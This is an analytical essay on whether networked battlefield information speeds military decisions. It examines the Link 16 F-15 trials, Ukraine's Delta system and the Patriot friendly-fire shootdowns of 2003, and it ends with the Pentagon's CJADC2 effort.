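Jerae Perez, an American sergeant first class who runs a recruiting station, argued in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that complete, live information can delay decisions. He describes a platoon leader whose drone video shows an empty tree line while the digital map from headquarters marks the enemy there. Messages keep arriving, and the information from each source seems certain. The leader hesitates because he must decide which source to believe, and every extra source adds to the work.

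A second Modern War Institute essay describes a leader who has a clear picture and already has the authority to act, but whose superiors are watching the same video. He waits to see whether one of them will object, because waiting feels safer than acting and risking blame in front of them.

Both mechanisms are plausible, but Perez argues from illustrative scenes. He gives no timings and doesn't compare leaders under observation with leaders left alone. He cites Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras to support his claim that the Army rewards visible compliance, but that claim concerns the leader's incentives and doesn't establish how many seconds the leader loses.

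Complaints about superiors watching operations are much older than his essays. During the Kosovo war of 1999, air commanders in Italy could see Serbian tanks on Predator video and tried to direct pilots to them by describing the landscape over the radio, which frustrated both commanders and pilots, according to the Mitchell Institute (2022). Techdirt's *Beaming The Battlefield Home* (2002) quotes a press report in which soldiers just back from a large ground assault said that live video had sometimes distracted them and had encouraged higher staffs to micromanage. These accounts are evidence of interference, but they don't measure delay. Officers in Iraq, by contrast, told Cammons and colleagues that their new networks had helped them decide faster.

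Uruzgan at least has a timed transcript, but it fits Perez's account badly. Five groups were watching the video, and the most senior officer among them wanted to hurry the strike. The captain waited because he lacked evidence and the vehicles were far away, and nothing suggests he was waiting for approval. He also had no conflicting displays to reconcile, because the crew had removed the main conflict by not passing on the analysts' view. If he had received it, it would probably have slowed him down, which would have been a good thing.

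The case also bears on Perez's proposal that staffs interrupt less and commanders limit their own watching. At Kandahar the night officer watched for hours and said almost nothing, and the most useful message of the morning would have been an interruption. Perez is writing about leaders at the point of contact, where a pause of a few seconds can lose a position, and restraint may well be right there. But in his second essay he assumes that the target is confirmed. Nearly everyone in the Predator crew thought their target was confirmed too, and a leader under fire can't easily tell when that belief is mistaken.

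One bad strike doesn't show how often units miss their chance because they hesitate. Investigators write thousands of pages about civilians killed in error and far fewer about targets that escaped while a lieutenant waited for a reply. Perez suggests part of a test, in which units could train for some periods without continuous observation and commanders could then compare their tempo and initiative. The exercise would also need some civilian convoys among the targets, because otherwise the leader who fired at everything would get the best score.

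## Link 16 and Ukraine's Delta: data shared directly between units

American fighter pilots once relied on a controller's voice for news of aircraft beyond the range of their own radars, much as the captain in Uruzgan relied on one man with a radio to learn what the cameras showed. Link 16, a radio network that sends this information as data, lets every fighter in a group display what the others' radars have detected. The U.S. Air Force compared it with voice radio in a very large set of mock air battles, and the results are the best measured evidence that direct sharing improves units' performance. Ukraine has since connected drones, guns and headquarters on a much larger scale, but the effects have been measured much less well.

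### Voice and data in the cockpit

American fighters often fly with the support of AWACS, a large aircraft whose rotating radar scans the surrounding sky every ten seconds. Without a data link, a controller on board reads out the positions of other aircraft over a voice channel that only one person can use at a time. In a 2005 study, Daniel Gonzales and three colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, estimated that a controller can describe about three aircraft in each ten-second scan. A fight between four fighters and four opponents, plus the AWACS, involves nine aircraft, so describing them all once would take thirty seconds. A jet flying at 300 metres a second covers nine kilometres in that time, so the first position is too old to use well before the controller reaches the last.

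The pilots have to place each spoken position on a mental map, estimate where the aircraft has gone since, and keep listening for the next position. Under stress they make mistakes, and each pilot ends up with a slightly different map.

Link 16 divides every second into 128 time slots. One slot is enough to send an accurate position and velocity for one aircraft, and everyone on the network receives every transmission. A cockpit screen combines these reports with detections from the fighter's own radar. Blue Force Tracker mostly showed ground crews their own side, but Link 16 also shows enemy aircraft, because a radar can easily detect a jet in open sky. An aircraft that no radar in the group has detected does not appear on the network.

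### The F-15 trials

In the mid-1990s Congress asked the Air Force to assess the value of Link 16. The Air Force flew more than 12,000 sorties (flights by a single aircraft) during normal pilot training. Some groups of F-15 fighters had both Link 16 and voice radio, while others had only voice radio. The fights ranged from two F-15s against two opponents to eight against sixteen, by day and by night. An AWACS always directed the F-15s. The opponents had only voice radio, and their capability stayed the same throughout.

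The Air Force counted how many enemy aircraft the F-15s "destroyed" for each one they lost.

| | Voice only | Voice and Link 16 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 | 2.6 times |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 | 2.6 times |

For every hundred enemy aircraft they shot down by day, the F-15s lost about 32 of their own with voice radio and about 12 with Link 16. The ratio doesn't show whether the linked pilots shot down more opponents, lost fewer aircraft, or both. The web summary of RAND's *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* rounds the gain up to "almost threefold", which slightly overstates it.

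The Air Force had found a large effect but had not established why it happened, and the Pentagon asked RAND to explain it. Pilots who had used the link described four changes. They could choose the most efficient line of attack sooner, so they could make more attacks before running low on fuel. Wingmen could attack too, whereas in a voice-only group they spend most of the fight guarding the leader against attackers from unknown directions. Fighters could use another aircraft's radar data to reach a good position before their own radars had detected the enemy. One fighter could also chase an opponent towards others waiting with their radars off, because every pilot could see their positions on the screen.

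The change in the wingman's job may matter most, because it roughly doubles the number of attacking aircraft. RAND could not work out how much of the gain came from each tactic.

To show how the link made these tactics possible, RAND scored the opening of a typical four-against-four fight. It scored a pilot's information on an aircraft's position 1 if it was less than a second old, 0.25 if it was between one and ten seconds old, and 0 if it was older. After averaging in similar scores for detecting, identifying and measuring the speed of each aircraft, RAND gave the voice-only group 0.40 and the linked group 0.91. These scores describe the two networks and include no observations of pilots.

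RAND also scored the quality of decisions, at 0.2 for voice and 1.0 for the link, but it had no record of any decision a pilot made. It based the scores on whether the information was good enough for the four tactics. The evidence that pilots decided sooner comes from two formal interviews and conversations with four other pilots, who said the link saved them time in working out where everyone was. RAND drew a time line to show this, but stated that it could not say how much time they saved. It claimed to have validated the theory that networks make forces more effective, then conceded a few lines later that it had not conclusively proved the part about better decisions, and the concession fits the evidence better. John Garstka, RAND's project monitor at the Pentagon, had co-written the books that set out the theory. That is a reason for caution about RAND's explanation of the kill ratios,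 but not about the ratios themselves, which the Air Force had reported years earlier.

### Pilots, tactics and small fights

RAND treats the two groups as identical except for the link. If the squadrons with the new equipment also had more experienced pilots, or practised harder with it, the ratios would include that advantage, and more sorties would not remove it. The averages also cover fights of very different sizes, so a group that flew more of the easy ones would look better than it was.

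The pilots said the linked groups also fought differently, so the ratios reflect both the network and the tactics. RAND wanted further research to separate the effect of the network from changes in tactics and in the make-up of the force.

Still, the difference in pilot skill would have to be very large to explain a gain of 2.6 times, and it would be odd for it to give the same advantage by day and by night. Tactics probably explain a lot of the gain, but most of the credit for those tactics belongs to the link, because a pilot can't chase an opponent towards a hidden colleague without knowing where the colleague is. The trials are good evidence that linked fighters win more often, but they reveal little about how quickly anyone made decisions.

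The result depends on conditions that few other kinds of fighting share. A fighter pilot needs to know a few simple things about each aircraft, namely that it is there, whose it is, where it is and how fast it is going. RAND doubted whether its method would work for less clear-cut information, such as a commander's intentions. The pilots also already had permission to fire, so they did not have to wait for a lawyer or a distant headquarters to approve a shot. The largest fights involved only 24 fighters, the opponents never had a data link of their own, and a training range has very few civilian sites, such as clinics, that a pilot could hit by mistake. In the terms of the truck example, the link shortened the steps that brought information to the person deciding, and few later steps could delay the pilot.

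On the ground the evidence is weaker. RAND also studied the Army's Stryker brigades, infantry units in wheeled armoured vehicles connected by digital networks. Government Executive's *Contrasting rescue missions show effects of networked military communications* (2007) reports that RAND's analysts compared a Stryker unit's rescue of a downed helicopter's crew at Tal Afar in Iraq, which took less than three hours, with the much bloodier attempt in Mogadishu in 1993. They concluded that digital networks and satellite radio contributed directly to the faster command at Tal Afar. But the Strykers were armoured, the troops in Mogadishu mostly rode in unarmoured trucks, and the enemy force at Tal Afar was smaller. The analysts reply, fairly, that the slow response in Mogadishu gave the enemy time to gather, but comparing two battles eleven years apart can't separate these causes. The equipment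 also didn't always work. An Army report on the first Stryker brigade in Iraq, covered in Nextgov's *A rough ride for battlefield systems* (2005), described command software that was slow, overheated and connected badly with other systems.

### From a drone to a gun

Delta, Ukraine's main system for sharing battlefield information, began in 2016 as a digital map. A volunteer group called Aerorozvidka built it for troops fighting in eastern Ukraine, and the Ministry of Defence took it over in 2023. *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, traces Delta's growth. CJADC2 is the Pentagon's long-delayed plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all its services. Soldiers open Delta's map on a phone, tablet or laptop, and senior commanders see the same map with wider access rights.

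Suppose a Ukrainian drone crew finds a rocket launcher beside a wood. The crew puts it on the map with a classification, a picture and a note of who reported it. An artillery unit eight kilometres away has set an alert for launchers in that area, so it gets a message. The gunners can contact the drone crew directly to ask whether the launcher is still there, and can watch the live video if the crew gives them access. They aim, fire and ask the crew where the shells landed, without anyone at brigade or corps having to judge the report and send it on.

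Two other programs help with the later steps. Kropyva is a map and calculator for tablets that first became popular with artillery crews, who use it to work out the gun's direction and elevation. When a user enters a target in GIS Arta, the software passes the job to guns that are in range and free, which is why journalists have compared it to a taxi app.

The chain was still incomplete when CSIS was writing, nearly three years into the full-scale war. Delta and Kropyva exchanged data but were not fully integrated, and the developers were still working on software to follow a target from the first sighting to confirmation of the hit. Some of the speed therefore came from people who could now find and call each other.

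Direct contact with the analysts would have mattered in Uruzgan, where the captain could not question them himself. Gunners using Delta can trace an entry to the person who made it, but they still have to ask that person about it, and they may not bother if the symbol and the photograph look convincing.

Headquarters still have a role. Eight situational awareness centres, in cities along the front, combine reports from drones, satellites, cameras and scouts. Drone crews book their flights through a module called Mission Control, which also lets higher headquarters assign areas of responsibility, manage flight paths and coordinate drones with electronic warfare and air defence, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI war room just got real* (2025). When a headquarters assigns an area in advance, it makes part of its decision about any launcher that later appears there.

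### How widely Ukraine uses it

Ukraine formally adopted Delta in August 2024. A year later the defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, signed an order to use it at every level of the forces. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence presented the deployment as complete in *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels*, but the defence publisher Janes reported that nobody could yet say when Delta would be fully integrated or whether it would become the main command system, and that Kropyva was still popular. Two months after the order, the ministry reported in *Order on implementing DELTA provides Defence Forces with a legal framework* that the number of new users each month had risen by 30 per cent and the number of units by nearly 10 per cent.

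By the summer of 2026 Delta had grown much larger. Troops were adding more than 8 million objects to the map every month, and the system was carrying more than 75,000 video streams a day, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. No staff could read about three new objects every second, so users depend on filters and alerts to show them the small part that concerns them. Delta also keeps everything, which helps analysts follow changes over months but means that filters have to exclude old entries, such as launchers spotted last week.

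### Claimed times and counted hits

The most repeated speed figure is for GIS Arta, which press accounts from 2022 credited with cutting the time needed to bring guns to bear on a target from about twenty minutes to about one. The claim, as usually quoted, omits when the timing starts and stops. If it starts when the drone crew enters the target, it excludes the time the crew spent finding and recognising it. If it stops when the gun gets its orders, it excludes loading, aiming and the flight of the shell. It is also unclear whether twenty minutes was an average or an unusually slow case, and how many fire missions either number is based on. One minute is plausible for a gun that is already loaded and in range, but it can't be typical of every target.

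The ministry's statements about Delta mostly do not include times. Shmyhal said in 2025 that it enabled the military to operate "faster, more precisely, and with greater coordination", but did not say how much faster. The independent assessment the ministry mentions covered whether Delta meets cybersecurity standards. CSIS spoke to the developers and described what the software does, but did not time any strikes. No independent source appears to have published a comparison like the Air Force's, with similar units fighting with and without the system.

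The ministry counts hits. In August 2025 it said Delta supported strikes on more than 2,000 targets a day. Haladei (2025) reported in *Ukrainian DELTA system has verified over 130,000 Russian targets hit* that the total since the order was over 130,000 by October, a quarter of them soldiers. Under the programme that rewards drone units, the monthly number of hits rose from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June.

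These figures measure throughput, not the time each target takes. They also depend on what crews record, and the ePoints programme gives units credit for confirmed hits, so crews have a strong reason to log every one. In early 2026 Mission Control replaced two paper forms, which probably moved some strikes into Delta that troops had recorded elsewhere. Ukraine may also have had more drones.

The totals also don't quite match. The ministry says Delta collected 820,000 reports on the results of engagements over the past year. If the monthly count never fell below January's, the first half of 2026 alone accounts for at least 729,000. Adding the 130,000 from the late summer and autumn of 2025 brings the total to 859,000, before counting the rest of that year. The ministry must be counting different things under similar names. Use has grown, but the figures can't show how much Delta contributed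 to that growth. The 2026 figures cover drone strikes, so they also can't show whether artillery fired any sooner.

### What AI detection adds

The ministry's innovation centre developed Avengers, software that searches video from drones and fixed cameras for enemy equipment. According to CSIS, the ministry reported that the software was detecting about 12,000 pieces of equipment a week, some of them camouflaged or hidden in woods. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* gives an average detection time of 2.2 seconds and an accuracy of 70 per cent "for unique units".

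The 2.2 seconds covers only one step. In the invented truck example, instant detection would save at most ten of the 120 minutes. The larger benefit is that software can search video nobody is watching, which makes it a good remedy for too much information. If 75,000 streams come in a day, most may have no analyst free, and software could find a launcher that would otherwise go unnoticed.

The 70 per cent accuracy figure is harder to interpret, because it could refer to how many vehicles the software finds, how many of its detections are right, or how often it names the correct type. If three detections in ten were wrong, a week's 12,000 would include 3,600 errors for people to catch. Missing three vehicles in ten would be much less serious, since people would have missed many of them anyway. CSIS reports that Avengers can tell decoys from real equipment but doesn't give an error rate, which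 would matter to an artillery crew with few shells to spare.

### Cut links and thin ammunition

Delta keeps its data on servers abroad, where Russian missiles cannot easily reach them. This means a soldier with no internet connection has no current map. Starlink, the satellite internet service owned by SpaceX, has supplied the connection along most of the front, so Delta depends heavily on one company's network.

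Russian forces had begun fitting Starlink terminals to their drones, which let them attack supply roads further behind the front. On 1 February 2026, SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine. Soon afterwards, the Institute for the Study of War, an American group that tracks the fighting, judged in *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* that the block was already weakening Russia's ability to target Ukrainian logistics. This is an early judgement about Russian drones, with no measured times, but it suggests how quickly an advantage from connectivity can disappear. Ukrainian gunners who lost Starlink could still calculate a shot on a tablet, but they would have to go back to getting their targets by radio.

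Jamming interferes with drones as well as with the network, and units can't share a sighting if the drone never sends back a picture. In the first months of the full-scale war, Ukrainian crews also jammed each other and competed for radio frequencies, and the Delta team built Mission Control partly to stop this.

A shortage of shells also limits the gain. For example, a battery that has thirty shells a day and needs ten for each target (both numbers are invented) can attack three targets a day, whether its observers report five or fifty and whether the reports take one minute or twenty. Better sharing still helps, because the gunners can choose the three best targets and hit them before they move. A crew that can correct its aim from live video may also need only seven shells per target, which would let it attack four. Beyond that point, faster reports only lengthen the queue of targets,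 as they did for the approvers in the earlier example.

### What the exercises tested

Ukrainian teams have taken Delta to several NATO exercises. In 2023 it exchanged data with 15 command systems from 10 countries, and over Link 16, which Ukraine needed for its F-16 fighters. At CWIX, an annual NATO event for testing whether members' systems can work together, the Ukrainians tested one data standard in one subject area in 2019 and five standards across thirteen areas in 2024. Delta also passed target and position data to TOPAZ, the Polish fire-control system for some of the guns Ukraine uses. Later that year, at an exercise in Portugal called REPMUS, the Ukrainian navy used Delta to coordinate more than fifty unmanned vehicles in the air, on land, and on and under the sea.

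All of this comes from CSIS, and it is impressive for software that volunteers started. It shows whether Delta can exchange data with other countries' equipment, the hold-up Dubaz complained about in Civil Affairs. The organisers didn't measure how long a strike took, or whether units with Delta beat units without it. A ground version of the F-15 trials, with the same brigade fighting some days with Delta and others with radio, would test this much better, and NATO has the training areas for it.

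### Faster decisions or fewer of them

Throughout a fight, a controller reading out positions to F-15s has to choose which three aircraft to mention in the next ten seconds, and the pilot won't hear about the fourth. Link 16 has two effects, neither of which requires anyone to think faster. It removes the controller's decision, and it gives the wingman enough information to choose targets, which increases the number of decisions the group makes.

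Delta removes decisions about what to relay in much the same way. In the chain of command that Zelaya and Keeley described, each headquarters must decide whether to pass a request up to the next. A gunner who can see the launcher on Delta's map doesn't need those decisions if the gun is in range and the unit has permission to fire.

In the invented truck example, the report took 20 minutes to reach the battalion's map and the request took 30 minutes to go up the chain of command. Sharing the sighting directly with a battalion that had its own gun would remove both delays, cutting the total from 120 minutes to 70. Making the planning ten times as fast saved only 18 minutes. Shared data probably helps most by removing delays like these, without speeding up anyone's judgement.

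Sharing data directly between units also removes the chance for someone at each headquarters to object. Someone at the fourth level might have known that the farm building was a clinic, or that another unit was about to fire at the same trucks. Delta can show the gunner some of this information, but only if someone has marked the clinic on the map or the other unit has logged its plan, and the gunner has the relevant layer switched on.

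## The Patriot missile system, 2003: letting a machine choose

The Patriot is the U.S. Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. A gunner who uses Delta still decides whether to fire, but a Patriot crew can leave that decision to a computer. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. They also shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

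### Why air defence came first

A supersonic missile can cross the last 19 to 74 kilometres to its target in under a minute, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *47 Seconds From Hell*. In that time, the crew must detect the missile, identify it and decide to fire, and the interceptor must reach it. If the interceptor's flight takes 25 seconds (an invented figure), the crew has less than 35 seconds for everything else. Each additional missile that arrives in the same minute requires another decision.

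According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an engineer at the manufacturer said that the logic in Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once someone gave the go-ahead, Safeguard's computer ran most of the battle. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, thinks that was reasonable for the opening salvo of a nuclear war, fought at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among many other aircraft, where it is much easier to misidentify a target. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode.

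In the 1991 Gulf War, ballistic missiles came in too fast for Patriot crews to control each step, so they switched to automatic mode against Iraq's Scuds. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft, but no Patriot hit one. The Army was very pleased with the system after the war. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the risks of automated command and control and urged the Army to be cautious with automatic mode, but he did not persuade it.

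### What the crew can still stop

A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where the crew watches symbols on a screen. Each symbol stands for a track, the system's running record of one moving object. The software classifies a track based partly on its flight profile and on identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which the battery sends a coded radio query and a device on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. If no answer comes, the software is more likely to classify the track as an enemy.

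In semi-automatic mode the software is a form of decision support, because a person must authorise every launch. In automatic mode the system makes the choice and fires unless a person stops it. In both modes the crew can abort an interceptor in flight or keep the launchers on standby so that they cannot fire. Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that it is nearly all or nothing, giving operators few points at which to influence an engagement.

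### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had begun its descent and was at about 5,500 metres. A Patriot crew below was watching for ballistic missiles, and their system displayed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic identification query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen instantly.

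The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry concluded that the Patriot crew had followed its rules for self-defence, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that U.S. Central Command reached the same conclusion. The board blamed the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile, among other things. Programmers had based the definition on the many types available worldwide, and it was so broad that a jet descending to land could fit it. The board thought it should have covered only the types Iraq was known to have.

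The crew's training made the mistake more likely. Instructors had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms. If this crew had held its fire, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it.

The crew also had very little outside information. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider air picture, in which the Tornado would probably have looked like a friendly jet with a broken transponder. Nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, and the board thought the poor link to headquarters might have been the reason.

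The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, was working, but the Tornado's was not. The board thought the most likely cause was a power failure that set off no cockpit warning, and it found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. There was a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the airmen could use it only if they knew about the failure. If the fault had also disabled Mode 1, loading the codes would not have produced a reply, and the wider air picture would have been the only safeguard left.

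The ministry's summary does not specify the battery's mode, but it describes people deciding to fire. Even so, the crew was highly vulnerable to automation bias because they had a minute to decide, no outside information and instructions to trust the display.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any battery fired. According to Hawley, they had the batteries put their launchers on standby and leave the software in automatic mode. The computer could still pick a target, but nothing would launch until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

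On 2 April, the day Marcone's battalion captured the bridge over the Euphrates, two Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to their carrier. According to Central Command's account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook Lieutenant Nathan White's jet for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Each report made the other units more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed White.

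Hawley's account differs in two ways. He writes that the missile track was false, caused by electromagnetic interference with the radar, and that the officer at the command centre did not mean to order a launch. The officer said "Bring your launchers to ready", and only wanted the batteries to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Its interceptor, a newer type called PAC-3 with its own seeker for the final approach, found no missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

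Hawley explains more than Central Command, which did not say in its summary how a jet came to look like a much faster missile. He also led the Army's study of crew performance after the shootdowns. But he was writing fourteen years later and had long argued against the automatic mode. If he is right, the standby rule gave an order to prepare the same effect as an order to fire, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

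Both accounts suggest that sharing data is not always a safeguard. The batteries and the command centre were in contact, and they shared a wrong classification over the link within seconds. Agreement between the two batteries proved little if the same interference or software had misled both. They needed a different kind of source, such as an air controller who knew where White's jet was.

The crew could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. An Army board thought there had been enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley calls the board's judgment hindsight, because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command eventually said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

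### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, noted that the nine missile engagements took place among some 41,000 coalition flights. A very small error rate matters a great deal when friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. Suppose the system handles friendly aircraft correctly on all but one flight in 20,000. Over 41,000 flights that gives about two mistakes, and with nine real targets the share of engagements against friendly aircraft is

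2 ÷ (9 + 2) ≈ 18 per cent.

Those are roughly the figures for 2003. If Iraq had launched 900 missiles during the same number of flights, the share would have been about 0.2 per cent. Patriot crews could therefore reasonably have trusted the software in the war its designers had in mind, but not in Iraq. The Defense Science Board similarly wrote that the largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq.

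The board also found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly. Exercises had already shown the weakness, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Most people assumed that Patriot, the AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships were combining what they detected, but the communication links and the means of matching one radar's tracks with another's did not exist, so a battery could be "very much alone".

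Army analysts had said much the same within months of the invasion. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), they called communications a "choke point" and reported that in earlier tests so many IFF queries had reached aircraft transponders that the transponders jammed. They also said that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years and had lost some of their skill at tracking everything else in the air. They advised against the automatic mode. One crew had left its battery on automatic while taking cover, and the battery wrongly targeted an American F-16, whose pilot mistook it for an enemy battery and fired on it.

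The automatic mode shortened only the time between classifying a track and launching. The classification depended on a working transponder, codes that somebody had loaded and reports from other radars. When these were missing, the computer had no more information than the crew did.

### The cost of waiting

If the symbol on the screen in Kuwait had been a real anti-radiation missile, a crew that used its one minute trying to reach headquarters would probably have lost its radar. The troops it was protecting would then have had no cover against ballistic missiles. The coalition also feared that Iraqi missiles might carry chemical warheads and wanted to intercept them at high altitude, which left crews even less time to decide.

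Patriot's record against the ballistic missiles was good. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, with no damage or deaths on the coalition side. Batteries chose not to fire at another six missiles because of where they would land, a Central Command spokesperson said in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information was less impressed, pointing out in *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) that the missiles were slower and easier to hit than Scuds, and that Patriot could not cope with Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. The Defense Science Board concedes that the missiles were slow but thinks their short range and the demand for high intercepts made them fairly difficult targets.

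After White's death the Air Force, which controls when Patriot units may fire, began requiring them to get its specific approval for every shot, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this in effect took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the coalition, so the rule was never tested.

Hawley criticizes how the Army used the automatic mode, but he doesn't want to abolish it. He accepts that a large salvo would overwhelm a crew that had to approve each shot.

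His position seems right for large missile attacks. It does not justify the Tornado shootdown, in which people had set the machine's limits far too wide. The F/A-18 shootdown is a harder case, because the false track was of a ballistic missile, the kind of target for which letting a machine choose is most justified.

### What changed afterwards

The Army added checks on decisions to fire, began to train crews on cases like those of 2003, and taught them to question the system's classifications. The Royal Air Force's senior commander recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of failure. The U.S. Air Force still held authority over Patriot's shots when Hawley wrote in 2017.

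Training was not much longer by then, and soldiers still moved on before they had mastered the job. Hawley reports that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

He also doubts the Defense Science Board's main remedy, giving operators more involvement and control. People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right. A general who asked for Hawley's help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army could have a person approve every shot and still get the same result if that person has been watching a quiet screen all day and has no information that the computer lacks.

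### Kuwait, 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which fired hundreds of ballistic missiles and thousands of attack drones at American forces. This was much closer to the mass attack that the designers of automatic air defence had expected. American and allied forces intercepted most of the missiles and drones, according to an Army report cited in KJLH's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack*.

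Friendly fire happened again on the morning of 2 March, Kuwaiti time, when Kuwait's air defences shot down three American F-15Es by mistake; all six crew members ejected safely (Ryan, *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*). Central Command's first statement did not identify the weapon, so the incident is not evidence for or against automatic firing.

Just before 10:00 on 1 March, an Iranian drone hit an Army command post at Port Shuaiba, a commercial harbour in Kuwait, and killed six soldiers in the deadliest attack of the war on American troops. The jet-powered Shahed dived vertically, and "none of the sensors picked it up", according to a person familiar with the findings, quoted in News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (2026). No alarm sounded, and soldiers heard an unfamiliar noise for about ten seconds.

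The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports that the soldiers had been in bunkers since 07:00 and came out after an "all clear" at about 09:38. The nearest air cover was a Patriot battery near another base, Camp Arifjan, and it was poorly equipped to shoot down drones. Neither of Patriot's modes could have helped, because without a track the software had nothing to classify and the crew had nothing to approve or veto.

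The Army's report says that intelligence had marked the port as an unlikely target, but soldiers told reporters that they had seen pre-war intelligence placing it on an Iranian target list, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. One soldier told the investigators that the regional command had said counter-drone equipment for the site "was not a priority". That is hard to reconcile with the report's conclusion that the Army had made every effort to prevent casualties.

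The military also had a recent warning that radar could miss such a drone. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. The first assessment, reported in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*, was that it had probably flown too low for anyone to detect. In January 2026 the Pentagon published advice on protecting bases from drones that get past air defences. The advice included netting and stronger overhead cover, neither of which depends on radar detecting the drone. The command post at Port Shuaiba had tall concrete walls but no added protection overhead.

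## Two proposals: better information for commanders, or choices made by machines

The soldiers at Port Shuaiba needed a sensor that could detect the drone above them. A Patriot crew facing ten missiles at once already has plenty of information and needs a system that can fire without waiting for the crew. American planners have turned each need into a proposal for the whole force. The first is to connect sensors to commanders and use software to condense what they receive. The second is to have people state the task and let machines assign the forces.

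### Connecting the sensors

The Pentagon began Joint All-Domain Command and Control in 2019 because it was concerned that most units lacked the data to find and act on large numbers of targets. "All-domain" means land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. In 2023 the Pentagon added allies to the plan and renamed it Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2. It requested more than $1.4 billion for the work in its 2025 budget.

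The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, spent more than two years examining the effort. Its April 2025 report, *Defense Command and Control*, describes the routine that CJADC2 is supposed to end. Analysts in a large operations centre use several screens, each with its own data format or secrecy level, and read from one system while typing into another. Officials call this "swivel chair" analysis.

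The Pentagon has had trouble defining the replacement. It first promised to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter", but a senior Air Force official told the auditors that people now largely regard this idea as unrealistic. Later briefings described CJADC2 as neither a purchasing programme nor a concept with a single end state. In October 2024 a joint team listed twelve functions that its systems should perform, such as tracking targets and generating courses of action. But GAO found no framework for deciding which purchases served the goal or for measuring progress. Several of the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a field such as transport, could not explain how their projects contributed. In April 2026 an article in the military magazine The Watch, *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (2026), still called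 CJADC2 a cornerstone of American plans. In July 2026 GAO still listed its recommendation for a framework as open.

The case for connecting commanders to more information rests on the assumption that the information they lack already exists somewhere in the system. At Uruzgan it was in the analysts' chat, but at Marcone's bridge it probably wasn't anywhere in the system.

Some of the obstacles to sharing information are technical, such as contractors' proprietary software, but GAO found that overly restrictive classification was a significant hindrance too. Advocates also assume that better connections will make the information available, but a faster network doesn't help an officer who lacks permission to read the file. Officials knew of nobody working on the classification problem, and the leaders of CJADC2 said it was beyond their purview.

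Finally, people who receive more information must make better decisions with it. The Pentagon's data office runs experiments about every three months that join existing systems together. U.S. Central Command says that one set of methods from these experiments let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day. This is the command's own estimate of throughput, with no count of how many targets were correct. Another result is closer to evidence of better decisions. Planners used to collect information from the operations and logistics staffs separately and combine it in slides. With the two systems joined, they can see at once whether supplies will support a course of action, and change it if not. The auditors report no times for this, but it would catch an unworkable plan before anyone worked for hours on refining it.

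### Condensing what arrives

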